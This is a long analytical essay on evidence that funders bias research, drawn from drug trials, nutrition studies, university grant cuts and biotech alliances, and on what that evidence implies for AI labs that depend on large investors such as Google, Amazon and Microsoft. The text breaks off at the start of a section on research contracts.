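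Research on artificially sweetened drinks shows that conclusions can closely follow a sponsor's interest. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) compared 31 reviews of whether these drinks affect weight. Makers of artificial sweeteners had funded four of the reviews, and competitors from the sugar and water industries another four. Results favoured the drinks in three of the four reviews funded by sweetener makers, but in only one of the 23 without industry funding (risk ratio 17.25, interval 2.34 to 127.29). All four reviews funded by sweetener makers reached favourable conclusions, as did 15 of the 23 without industry funding. All four funded by competitors reached unfavourable conclusions.

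These numbers are very small. When Mandrioli and colleagues left out reviews that disclosed no funding, the risk ratio for results fell to 7.5 and the difference in conclusions was no longer statistically significant. The results of 12 of the 31 reviews were too confused to classify. Still, the competitors' reviews show that industry money doesn't always make a product look safe. Google's influence on Anthropic could likewise depend on whether its interest as a part-owner or as a competitor was stronger.

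*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 500 studies on meat and health. The researchers classified each study's conclusion before looking at its industry ties. Of the 78 studies with declared ties, 69% favoured meat, compared with 9% of the 323 without any. They report an odds ratio of 16.4 after adjusting for study quality and broad design, and describe this as "16 times more likely". But an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities, and the unadjusted percentages differ by a factor of about eight. The studies also covered many outcomes, from cancer to nutrition. If the industry mostly funded work on meat as a source of nutrients while others studied cancer, much of the gap would come from honest answers to different questions, and the finding would be partly agenda bias.

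Other nutrition comparisons range from large gaps to almost none. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice, in which the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher with full industry funding. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry found harm, compared with seven of the other 19. Akl and Khamis cite a later systematic review that found a risk ratio of 1.31 for favourable conclusions, but the interval of 0.99 to 1.72 just includes no difference. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings. A position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition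 interventions*, accepts that sponsorship can bias research but argues that bias isn't necessarily greater in studies funded by the food industry.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 63 animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, and found an average benefit of about 2.0 standard deviations in studies without industry money and about 0.7 in those with it. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a drug company wants to avoid exaggerated results at this stage because they could lead it to waste money on human trials. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-backed studies drew conclusions that favoured statins, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones. An AI lab might similarly want accurate tests when it decides whether to keep developing a model, but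 flattering ones when it describes the model to customers.

### Selection, disclosure and categories

Companies may simply fund what they already expect to work. Suppose a drug company pays for large trials only of drugs with a 70% chance of success, while public agencies test less certain ideas with a 55% chance. Even if every researcher is honest, the company's trials would succeed about 1.27 times as often, which matches Cochrane's ratio. The data Cochrane pooled can't separate this kind of selection from bias. A better test keeps the drugs the same and varies only the sponsor, as the economist Tamar Oostrom has done with matched trials.

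Selection takes a different form in the reviews of sweetened drinks. The reviews all covered the same type of product, so sweetener makers couldn't have gotten better results by choosing a better product. But they could have chosen reviewers who already liked it. Their funding would then affect who wrote the reviews without changing any reviewer's opinion. Similarly, an investor can choose a lab because it already releases models quickly, and the lab's later speed would then be weak evidence that the investor caused it.

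When incomplete disclosure causes sponsored studies to be counted as independent, a comparison will usually understate the real difference between the two groups. Of the 204 publications that Fabbri traced to Coca-Cola and Mars projects, 63 disclosed neither funding nor a conflict of interest. Mandrioli and colleagues found undisclosed author conflicts of interest in 13 of the 31 reviews they examined. The meat studies fit this explanation. Where industry ties were unclear, 23% of conclusions were favourable, which is between the figures for the other two groups.

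The results also depend on how reviewers define their categories. Mandrioli and colleagues counted an inconclusive review as favourable to sweetened drinks because its conclusion is consistent with the drinks not causing weight gain. That choice is defensible, but it helps explain why 15 of the 23 reviews without industry funding had "favourable" conclusions. Reviewers make a similar judgement when they decide whether a study of a single nutrient serves industry. Researchers also have a scientific reason to study single nutrients, which are easier to vary in a trial than whole diets.

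Many of these findings also come from the same people. Bero co-wrote Fabbri's review, all three nutrition-agenda studies, the Cochrane review, the work on sweetened drinks and the animal study of statins. The agreement among these findings is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced them. But she and her colleagues published the null result on cohort studies and the reversed one on statins even though they expected industry bias, which is a reason to trust them.

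The comparisons are good evidence that commercially sponsored drug studies report favourable findings more often than other drug studies. The nutrition evidence is less consistent. Company documents show that some sponsors deliberately redirected research, but the counts of research topics don't show how common this is or how much it changed a whole field.

### A skewed agenda in an AI lab

Coca-Cola's exercise research has a fairly direct counterpart in AI. A lab could do a lot of honest work on how criminals misuse its models and very little on whether the models behave dangerously on their own. It could study how individuals can protect themselves from bad advice but neglect what happens when millions of people rely on the same model. Each study might be useful and correct, but together they would attribute the problem to users and leave the decision to release the model unexamined.

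To detect such a skew, outsiders would need to know how a lab divides its researchers' time and its chips between topics. Published papers are a poor substitute because the lab chooses what to publish. Whoever sorts the work by topic should set the categories in advance and, where possible, not know which lab it came from. Undisclosed funding would be less of a problem than in nutrition research, since the large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are public knowledge. But comparison would be harder than with drug trials, which number in the thousands, because there are only a handful of frontier labs.

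The drug and nutrition studies mostly compare research funded by companies that sell a product with research funded by organizations that don't, which is slightly different from measuring dependence on an investor. An AI lab sells its own product, so it has a commercial reason to avoid awkward questions even without a dominant investor. The studies are therefore better evidence of how commercial interest affects research than of what an investor such as Amazon or Microsoft adds to that effect. A food company can also choose which studies to pay for, whereas an investor in a lab usually funds the whole company and leaves its managers to choose the projects.

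A skewed research agenda could in one respect do more damage in an AI lab than in a university. Coca-Cola's grants can add exercise studies without removing any sugar studies, because other funders may still pay for those. A lab has a limited number of researchers and chips, so assigning them to one problem takes them away from another. Outside scientists often can't take over the neglected work because they lack access to the lab's unreleased models.

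## Natural experiments in drug trials and university research

A natural experiment can help to separate a sponsor's influence on research from its choice of what to fund. Researchers compare cases in which the funder differs but almost everything else is the same, either because different parties happened to run the same test or because an outside event removed one funder. Economists have done this with psychiatric drugs and with university scientists. Neither design assigns funders at random, so researchers must still argue that the remaining differences don't matter.

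### The same drugs under different sponsors

The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next 15 years it paid for trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials of the same two drugs, so Wyeth couldn't have produced the gap by testing a better drug or picking a weaker rival. But with only three trials in the second group, chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about 12% of the time if funding made no difference.

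Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer paid for the trial, supplied the data or had ties to an author. In simplified form, her equation is

efficacy = average for this drug in this pairing + β × sponsored + controls + error

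Efficacy is how much better the drug did than the placebo or, if the trial had no placebo, than the weakest drug in the trial. "Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's own maker is involved and 0 if not, so β is the extra efficacy a drug shows when it is sponsored.

In sponsored trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of two points. The sponsorship effect for this pairing is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Comparing 47% with 25% would overstate the effect, because patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials.

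Across all the pairings, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on an average advantage of 0.35. The 95% range, based on the standard error, is roughly 0.07 to 0.27. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in their trial, on a base of 39%. Oostrom confirms that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, as sceptics of the older comparisons suspected. Her estimate excludes both effects.

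Timing might explain part of the sponsorship effect. A drug may win approval partly because its early trials had good results by chance, and sponsored trials tend to come about four years earlier than other trials comparing the same treatments. When Oostrom used only trials published after approval, the effect fell by 15% and remained statistically significant. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave large trials more weight.

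The 49% figure also combines two kinds of comparison. The effect was 83% when a company's trials were compared with those of a competitor, which has the opposite interest, and 39% when the comparison included trials without an industry sponsor. The lower figure better shows how far a sponsor's results differ from those of researchers with no product to sell.

Oostrom's result comes mainly from antidepressants. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, likewise found that sponsors' drugs had no average advantage on overall symptoms in blinded trials (0.00, interval −0.05 to 0.04). They did have a small advantage on negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal, and patients taking them less often needed medicine for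 movement side effects. But this analysis compares the sponsor's drug with its rival in the same trial, not with the same drug under another funder. A newer drug may really cause fewer movement problems, and bias could make a slightly worse drug look equal to its rival. The study is a reason not to apply Oostrom's 49% to every class of drug, but it isn't evidence against her design.

### Hidden results and trial design

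A sponsor could influence a trial by choosing the patients or the dose before the results are known, or by deciding what to publish afterwards. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and concluded that it did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's supporters did not expect it to help.

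Oostrom found little sign that design choices of this kind explain the gap in her data. Within a pairing, sponsored and other trials were similar in size, length, dose, severity of illness and dropout rate. She used each drug's past performance with different patients and trial designs to predict how much sponsors could have gained from the designs they chose, and estimated the gain at 4% of the sponsorship effect. The interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still account for a substantial part of the effect. She also had no data on some features that may matter, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

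The evidence on publication is stronger. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. An extra standard deviation of efficacy raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points for sponsored drugs and by three points for the others, and the three-point increase could be chance. The effect of sponsorship was smaller after medical journals began to require pre-registration, the public recording of a study's plan before its results are known.

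The share of the 49% that comes from hidden trials depends on how many there are. Adding the 77 known ones to the data reduces the sponsorship effect by 20%. But Oostrom also checked 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found that her data contained results for only 23% of them, which suggests that about three trials are missing for each one she could see. If she multiplies only the known unpublished trials by four, the effect falls by about half. If she assumes three missing trials for every trial in the data, and that all of them resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%. That last assumption is strong, since companies may have abandoned some trials for reasons unrelated to the results. She concludes that publication explains most of the effect, though she calls the calculation a back-of-the-envelope exercise.

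Regulators' files show more directly what companies leave out. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues compared these files with journal articles. For 12 older antidepressants, journals accurately reported only 11% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive. For four newer ones, journals accurately reported seven of 15 such trials and all 15 positive trials. One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and only the positive ones appeared in journals.

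A company can also publish an unfavourable trial but change which results it emphasises. Journals reported statistically significant results for two trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA counted as negative. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* found that using the FDA's data lowered the apparent benefit of each of the 12 older drugs by between 10% and 41%. Missing trials can't be the only cause, because the benefit fell by about a tenth even for fluoxetine (Prozac) and a slow-release form of paroxetine, which had no unpublished trials.

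The FDA comparisons can't show that sponsorship caused the omissions, because they don't include independent trials, and academics may also lose interest in a failed study. Oostrom's data include both kinds of trial, and publication depended on the result much more when the drug's maker was involved. However, the studies aren't fully independent. Her data come from two large reviews, one led by Cipriani and the other by Leucht.

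### When public money disappears

Drug trials show how a sponsor's stake affects results, but not what happens to researchers who lose a disinterested funder and have to look for another. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studies the second question using records of every research grant at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. It links the people paid from those grants to patents, biomedical publications and tax records.

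Babina and colleagues looked for federal research programmes whose budget fell by at least 40% in one year, after two fairly steady years, and later recovered. They found 61, each covering a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease. About 1,300 researchers had received more than half their funding from one of these programmes before the cut. The comparison group was 16,700 researchers who relied on programmes that never had such a cut. The team compared how outcomes changed in the two groups, allowing for differences between lead researchers and for anything that affected a whole university department in a given year.

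The method works if the cuts had nothing to do with the scientific promise of the field. Interviews and case studies suggested that an agency had usually raised one programme's budget and taken the money from others more or less arbitrarily. The two groups had similar funding, patents and publications before the cuts. The effects on startups and patents were concentrated among researchers who were likely to need new money because their grants were at least two years old. Startups and patents in the wider industries and technologies linked to these programmes did not change, although they probably would have if the fields had been in decline.

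The programmes recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding fell by about 28% and stayed down. The table converts the main estimates into numbers per 1,000 researchers a year.

| Outcome | Average | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at brand-new high-tech firms | 2.3 | −1.8 (about 80% of the average) |
| Researchers named on a new patent | 2.3 | +2.6 (roughly double) |
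| Publications | 302 | −47 (15%) |
| Publications on basic science | 85 | −22 (26%) |
| Publications that patents later cite | 43 | +12 (29%) |

The estimated 80% fall in startups is uncertain, because few researchers ever join a brand-new high-tech firm and the margin of error includes a fall of only 13%. The drop in total publications loses statistical significance when the calculation allows for researchers in the same department or programme having similar luck. The declines in basic, highly cited and high-impact papers remain significant. Most of the extra patents were less-cited ones.

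### Lost money or a new owner

Researchers who lost federal money partly replaced it with private funding, which here includes money from nonprofits as well as companies. In fields that get at least some private funding, these researchers' private funding rose by 29%, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Across all fields it rose by 15%, which could be due to chance. Total funding still fell by 14%, so after a cut researchers had less money and a different mix of funders.

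Babina and colleagues consider three explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | High-tech startups | Patents | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less money for research | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| A shift from basic to applied research | More | More | Fewer basic ones |
| Private funders claim the results | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| What happened | Fewer | More | Fewer, especially basic ones |

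They favour the explanation that private funders claim the results, which they call appropriation. A company that pays for research usually wants rights to the results, whereas federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish their findings or build a company on them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the algorithm behind Google as students on a federally funded project, and the government claimed no rights to it, though a corporate sponsor might well have done so.

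Patent ownership supports this account. More than 40% of the patents that went to private firms went to the firm that had funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected if every company in the data were equally likely to receive a given patent. But a battery maker funds battery research and also has more use for a battery patent than a drug company does, so the true benchmark must be higher than 1.6%, though probably far below 40%.

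Direct ownership also explains only a small part of the extra patenting. The cuts led to about 3.9 more patents per 1,000 researchers a year, and private firms owned only about 0.5 of them. If sponsors gained from the rest, it must have been in other ways, such as through licences from the university.

The design can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of changing funders, because both happened to the same people at the same time. *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, used the cuts to estimate the effect of the federal share of funding and found that a higher share reduced patenting and increased high-tech startups. That estimate is valid only if the cuts affected these outcomes solely by changing the mix of funders, which is hard to believe when total funding also fell. The other two explanations could also combine to produce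 the observed pattern, with lost money preventing startups and a turn to applied work producing patents. Babina and colleagues accept that there may have been several causes.

Job changes are another complication. The cuts reduced the chance of working at a university by about 30%, and someone who moves to a company will normally patent for that company and publish less. In the 2020 version, a lower federal share made researchers more likely to join an established firm, but the published version mentions no consistent effect. A further check, on 27 temporary budget increases, is hard to use. The published paper describes their effects as the reverse of the cuts' effects, yet it reports less high-tech entrepreneurship after both.

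### The price of changing a scientist's direction

Private funders would have needed a lot of money to steer researchers directly to other topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied grants that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, set aside for topics it wanted scientists to take up. He measured how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and estimated how much money it would take to draw in scientists from further away. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation on this measure, which Myers describes as a small difference in substance, required four times the usual funding, or about $1 million more a year. This figure is from his working paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

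Scientists' familiarity with a topic affected whether they applied for a grant far more than the grant's size did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, which may more than repay the extra cost of directed funding.

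These results fit with the idea that it costs a funder less to change who owns or sees a finding than to change what a scientist works on. Funders can still influence research agendas, because a sponsor like Coca-Cola can pay scientists who already study exercise to do more of it, without persuading anyone who studies sugar to switch topics.

An AI lab can change direction more easily than a university can. Its managers can move a researcher and the chips she uses from alignment to product work without offering her a grant. She may resist or resign, and Myers's results suggest that she will be less useful at first in an unfamiliar field. But a lab that is hiring quickly can change its mix of research by choosing which teams to expand. Myers's $1 million is therefore probably much too high an estimate of what it would cost an investor to shift a lab's agenda.

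### Suppression, secrecy and abandoned work

The finding most applicable to AI is that interested parties withhold unfavourable results. A lab that tested a model for dangerous abilities several times could publish only the least alarming result, and an outsider who repeated that one test might find nothing wrong with it. A better check, based on Oostrom's method, would be to have the lab, a contractor it pays and an unconnected group each run the same test on the same model, then compare their results. A consistent gap would be good evidence of outcome bias, but it would not show whether the lab was protecting its own sales or pleasing an investor.

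Babina and colleagues' work suggests that a lab that replaces donations with money from a strategic investor may publish less and give up more rights over its results. This matters for safety because other labs can use a method for making models safer only if they can learn about it. The parallel is imperfect because university researchers turned to private funders after losing money, while OpenAI and Anthropic had far more to spend after they took on large investors. If the loss of money caused much of the decline in publications, the same decline need not occur at a lab with a growing budget.

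None of these studies measures whether researchers abandon safety work. Oostrom's data include only trials that took place, so they omit any that a company cancelled in advance to save money. She, like Turner and colleagues, measured how well drugs work, not whether they cause harm. Babina and colleagues counted papers, patents and jobs, which can show a fall in basic research but not which projects stopped or why.

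A natural experiment on how investor dependence affects safety priorities would need an event that suddenly changed a lab's dependence on one investor for reasons unrelated to safety. A new chip supplier or a fire at a data centre might qualify. Researchers would also need a record of the safety work the lab had planned before the event, so they could see how much of it the lab still carried out.

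## Biotechnology firms backed by large drug companies

A research firm's dependence on one backer rarely changes suddenly in AI, but it does so fairly often in biotechnology. Young biotechnology firms usually have one or two drugs in development and no products to sell. When investors are keen to buy their shares, they can pay for research by selling them. When investors aren't, many firms turn to a large drug company, which funds the work in return for the right to sell the drug. The drug company may also provide factories, experience with regulators and a sales force, much as a cloud company gives an AI lab data centres and a marketplace. Economists call these arrangements alliances.

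### Which decisions the partner controls

Lerner and Merges studied 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995 and found that research firms with more money kept more control rights. They tracked 25 rights that a contract could give to the funding company, which received about nine on average. They also report how often each pair of rights appeared together, which implies how common each right was. The funding company could shelve a project in about 93% of the alliances and leave without giving a reason in about 32%. It could delay the research firm's publications in about 35% and suppress them in about 18%, and it had at least one of these two powers in nearly half.

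A delay in publication can be harmless, because a firm may need time to file a patent first. A right to suppress results is more worrying. But the counts cover only the rights partners had, and some partners may never have used them.

Research firms with more equity gave up fewer rights, but the link is modest. An extra $100 million of shareholders' equity went with about one fewer right given up. $100 million is a large difference for these firms, since one with $41 million in total assets was already well above average. Equity, patents and market conditions together explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of rights the partner got. Partners also received more rights over early-stage projects. This seems to contradict Aghion and Tirole's theory, because the research firm's effort is hardest to specify in a contract during early research. Lerner and Merges caution that this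 simple correlation may reflect other differences between the firms.

A cash shortage can force a firm to give an investor extensive control. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs into the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it received. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and took eight of its eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and a large majority on the joint board that approved research projects. Ciba-Geigy could also block ALZA from forming alliances with anyone else. Even so, ALZA's researchers often worked around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions. In 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and sold its shares back.

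ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money, so it sold shares to the public first, in May 1991. Seven months later it signed an alliance that gave it an equal role in planning U.S. marketing.

Good contract terms didn't protect a firm from losing its partner. In 1992 Repligen and Eli Lilly agreed to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, and they divided control mostly by expertise. Repligen had wide freedom in developing the main drug, while Lilly controlled marketing. The drug reached human trials within thirteen months. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but could still end it without overruling Repligen's scientists, and it pulled out three months later, citing changed internal priorities.

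### Alliances from lean years

Weak science could explain both why a firm gets poor terms and why its alliance later fails. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, avoid part of this problem by looking at overall stock market conditions, which no small firm controls. They too used 200 biotechnology alliances from 1980 to 1995. Firms that signed when the market offered little money were more likely to give the partner most of the control, and their alliances were significantly less successful. According to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, these alliances were less likely to produce an FDA-approved drug.

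When the market recovered, the partners were unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements. The small firms had probably accepted the original terms because they couldn't raise money elsewhere. If the terms had suited both sides, a rise in share prices would have given them little reason to change them.

An earlier version of the study, by Lerner and Tsai (2000), links the poor results more specifically to agreements that were signed in years when funding was scarce and gave the partner most of the control. This makes lost control a more likely cause than scarce funding alone. But the firms that most needed a partner in those years may also have had the least promising drugs.

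The two sets of results don't match perfectly. Lerner and Merges found no significant relationship between market conditions and the total number of rights the partner received, but they did find one for a group of five central rights, including managing clinical trials and marketing the product. In a lean year, a firm may therefore give up its most important rights without giving up many more rights in total.

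OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. Microsoft let OpenAI sell through other clouds two months after OpenAI announced its large 2026 funding round. One case can have many explanations, but the biotechnology results suggest looking most closely at the terms a lab accepted when it had the fewest alternatives.

### Small firms that keep weak drugs going

Small firms also make bad decisions when no partner is involved. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs from publicly traded companies that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms with no more than $30 million in yearly revenue were developing 96 of the drugs, and established companies were developing the other 139.

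Drugs go through three phases of trials before approval. Phase I is small and mainly tests safety, Phase II tests both safety and whether the drug works, and Phase III may involve thousands of patients. After Phase I, a manager who wants to continue with a drug will do so if

p × X − I + b ≥ A

where p is the chance that Phase II succeeds, X is what the drug is then worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the firm could get for the drug by stopping. The remaining term, b, is the manager's private benefit from continuing, such as keeping a job that depends on this drug. Suppose a trial costs $23.5 million, has a 10% chance of success and would lead to a drug worth $200 million, while an abandoned drug is worth nothing. Continuing loses $3.5 million on average, but a manager will continue if b is larger than that. In a company with many drugs, senior managers can move people and money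 to a better one, so b should matter less.

The results broadly fit this prediction. In the table, a small firm is cash-rich if it had at least $30 million.

| | Established companies | Small firms with less cash | Cash-rich small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, reached Phase III within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
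| Phase III drugs as a share of all that entered | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in the small firms' Phase II trials and 12% in the established companies'. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of small firms are reluctant to give up their only drug, and that spare cash lets them carry on. They also checked whether small firms took more risks because they were aiming for bigger payoffs, but the few drugs these firms launched had average sales of $108 million in their third year, compared with $204 million for those of established companies.

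Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation, though. It would add weak drugs to Phase II without removing any good ones, so about the same share of all the drugs should eventually reach Phase III. That share was far lower for cash-rich small firms, which probably started with worse drugs or were worse at developing them. *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003) used data on more than 900 firms and found a similar but weaker pattern in the early trials. It attributed the large firms' later success to experience.

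There is little sign that partners stop hopeless drugs. Small firms had an alliance for 60 of their 96 drugs, and these were about as likely to move forward as the ones they developed alone. Evidence on whether a partner improves a drug's chances is mixed. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) cites one study in which licensed drugs succeeded more often than drugs a company developed itself, and two in which they succeeded less often.

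An AI lab that is independent of its investors may therefore be no more cautious than one that isn't. Its founders and staff may have staked their careers on one line of models, and if it has plenty of cash, nobody can force it to pause by withholding money. A dominant investor could force a pause, but the drug alliances suggest that it often won't. The comparison is limited because Guedj and Scharfstein judge drugs mainly by whether they shrink tumours. Continuing with a drug that doesn't work mostly wastes money, while releasing a dangerous AI model can harm people who had no part in the decision.

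### Projects that owners and investors stop

Large companies can also stop promising work because it threatens a product they already sell. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer acquisitions*, found that companies that bought another firm were 23.4% less likely to continue developing its drug projects if those projects overlapped with their own existing drugs. If buyers continued 20 of every 100 projects without an overlap, for example, they would continue about 15 of every 100 with one. The effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years left. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of drug-company acquisitions, or about 50 a year, serve to end a competing project.

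Cunningham and colleagues found that most employees left after these acquisitions, and that buyers didn't go on to use the technology or develop chemically similar drugs. This suggests that buyers didn't drop projects because they wanted only the firm's staff or technology. The pattern of dropped projects also held when the acquired firm had only one drug, so the buyer wasn't just choosing the best of several.

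Buyers must report acquisitions above a certain value to the competition authorities. The study also found that 1.79% of the drugs acquired in deals just below that value reached the market, compared with 9.09% just above it. This is consistent with buyers keeping the deals they wanted to hide small enough to avoid review. However, the gap may depend on very few drugs, since one launch in 56 gives 1.79% and one in 11 gives 9.09%.

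An investor can slow a firm down without buying it. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied drug start-ups that shared a venture capital investor, a fund that buys stakes in young companies. They found that 39% of start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor. If two start-ups shared an investor and one made progress on a drug, the one that was behind was less likely to advance its own closely related drug or to raise more venture capital. Knowledge at Wharton explains that the investor could still profit from the lagging firm by moving it to a project that didn't overlap.

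Two motives could produce this result. The effect was stronger where research was expensive, which suggests investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where there were few competitors, which suggests they wanted to protect the leading firm from competition. Li and colleagues conclude that shared ownership was probably good for society overall. Leccese, another economist, found that start-ups whose investor had already backed a competitor raised more money than start-ups that didn't share an investor with a competitor, and that the company backed earlier usually lost out.

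Frontier AI research is expensive and few labs compete in it, and Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. By this reasoning, a shared investor might prefer that the two labs not repeat each other's work. That could be a mistake for safety testing, where some duplication is useful because a second lab can catch a result that the first reported too favourably.

Neither study shows investors cutting safety work. A company that buys a rival to stop its drug keeps a product off the market. The closest AI equivalent would be Google trying to delay Claude to protect Gemini, and longer testing would help it do that. Google also lacks the legal control over Anthropic that a buyer gets with an acquisition.

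### How corporate investors can increase research

Other evidence suggests that corporate money helps young firms innovate. In *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014) compared start-ups that had a corporate investor with those backed only by independent venture capital funds. The corporate-backed firms produced more patents, even though they were younger, riskier and less profitable. The result held among similar firms that had gone public, and when comparing changes over time among all venture-backed firms. One likely reason is that a parent company in a related field understands the technology better than a financial investor does.

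Corporate investors also choose which firms to back. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* finds that companies start investing in outside firms after their own innovation declines, and that they look for start-ups that work on similar technology but know things the investor doesn't. Such an investor wants the research to succeed because it hopes to use the results. A drug company that already sells a treatment for the same disease has much less to gain from a second treatment.

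The two sets of findings can both be true because corporate investors tend to help research that adds to their own business and may stop research that competes with it. The studies also measure different things. A start-up with five projects could lose the one that overlaps with its investor's product and still file more patents on the other four. An AI lab might likewise do more research in total after taking a strategic investor's money but drop a line of work the investor disliked.

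Patents are also a poor measure of the research that matters most for safety. The university researchers in Babina and colleagues' study patented more after losing federal money but published less. A firm that patents more may be discovering more or keeping more of its discoveries to itself.

Support from a corporate investor may not last, either. Ma found that companies close their investment programmes once their own innovation recovers. If this holds in AI, Google and Amazon would have less reason to support Anthropic as their own models improve, although their shares and computing contracts would still give them a stake in its success. Some corporate investors later buy the firms they back, which gives them the power to end a project. In *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies*, Benson and Ziedonis (2010) studied 61 leading corporate investors from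 1987 to 2003 and found that they had already invested in one in five of the start-ups they bought.

### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

Anthropic has far more cash than the small drug firms in Guedj and Scharfstein's study. Half of those firms' drugs belonged to companies with about $35 million or less in cash, roughly two years of research spending, while Anthropic had $131 billion even before its November share sale. Like ImmuLogic, it can now raise money from the public before it negotiates with a partner. Even with cash, though, a lab may have to wait years for new data centres, whereas a small drug firm with cash can usually hire another company to run its trials.

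Drug regulation makes a bigger difference. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has given the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and works. A partner that skipped the safety trials couldn't sell the drug there, so it has a strong reason to pay for them. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs, in 2000 dollars, of $15.2 million for a Phase I trial and $86.3 million for a Phase III trial. Those are large sums for a small firm but not for a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions a year from the drug.

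No equally general requirement applies to AI models. A lab that cuts two months from its testing can usually start selling the model two months earlier, so the investor gains from the skipped testing, whereas a drug company would lose the whole product.

Most drug safety trials don't count as costly safety work, because a firm that cared only about revenue would run them too. The nearest equivalent would be research that the regulator doesn't require, such as a long study of rare side effects that might reduce sales. None of these biotechnology studies measures whether partners discourage such research. A finding that alliances ran all their safety trials would therefore be very weak evidence about whether an AI investor would tolerate a voluntary delay.

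The regulator also limits what a firm can do with a bad result. A drug company may interpret its data generously, but the FDA decides whether the drug goes on sale. An AI lab usually runs its own safety tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model, so pressure from an investor could affect all three steps. A law requiring proof of safety before release would give AI investors a reason to pay for the tests it covered, but no new reason to pay for others. A lab might even move staff from other safety tests to the required ones.

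## Research contracts: how sponsors keep control, and which safeguards have been tested

Regulators can make a drug company run safety trials, but a contract often determines who may publish the results. Companies usually pay university doctors to recruit and treat the patients, and their contract normally contains a publication-rights clause, which sets out whether the company may review, delay or block what the doctors write. Outsiders know more about these clauses than about most private agreements because ethics committees keep copies of trial protocols (the plans researchers submit for approval), which often describe the terms.

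### What the contracts allow

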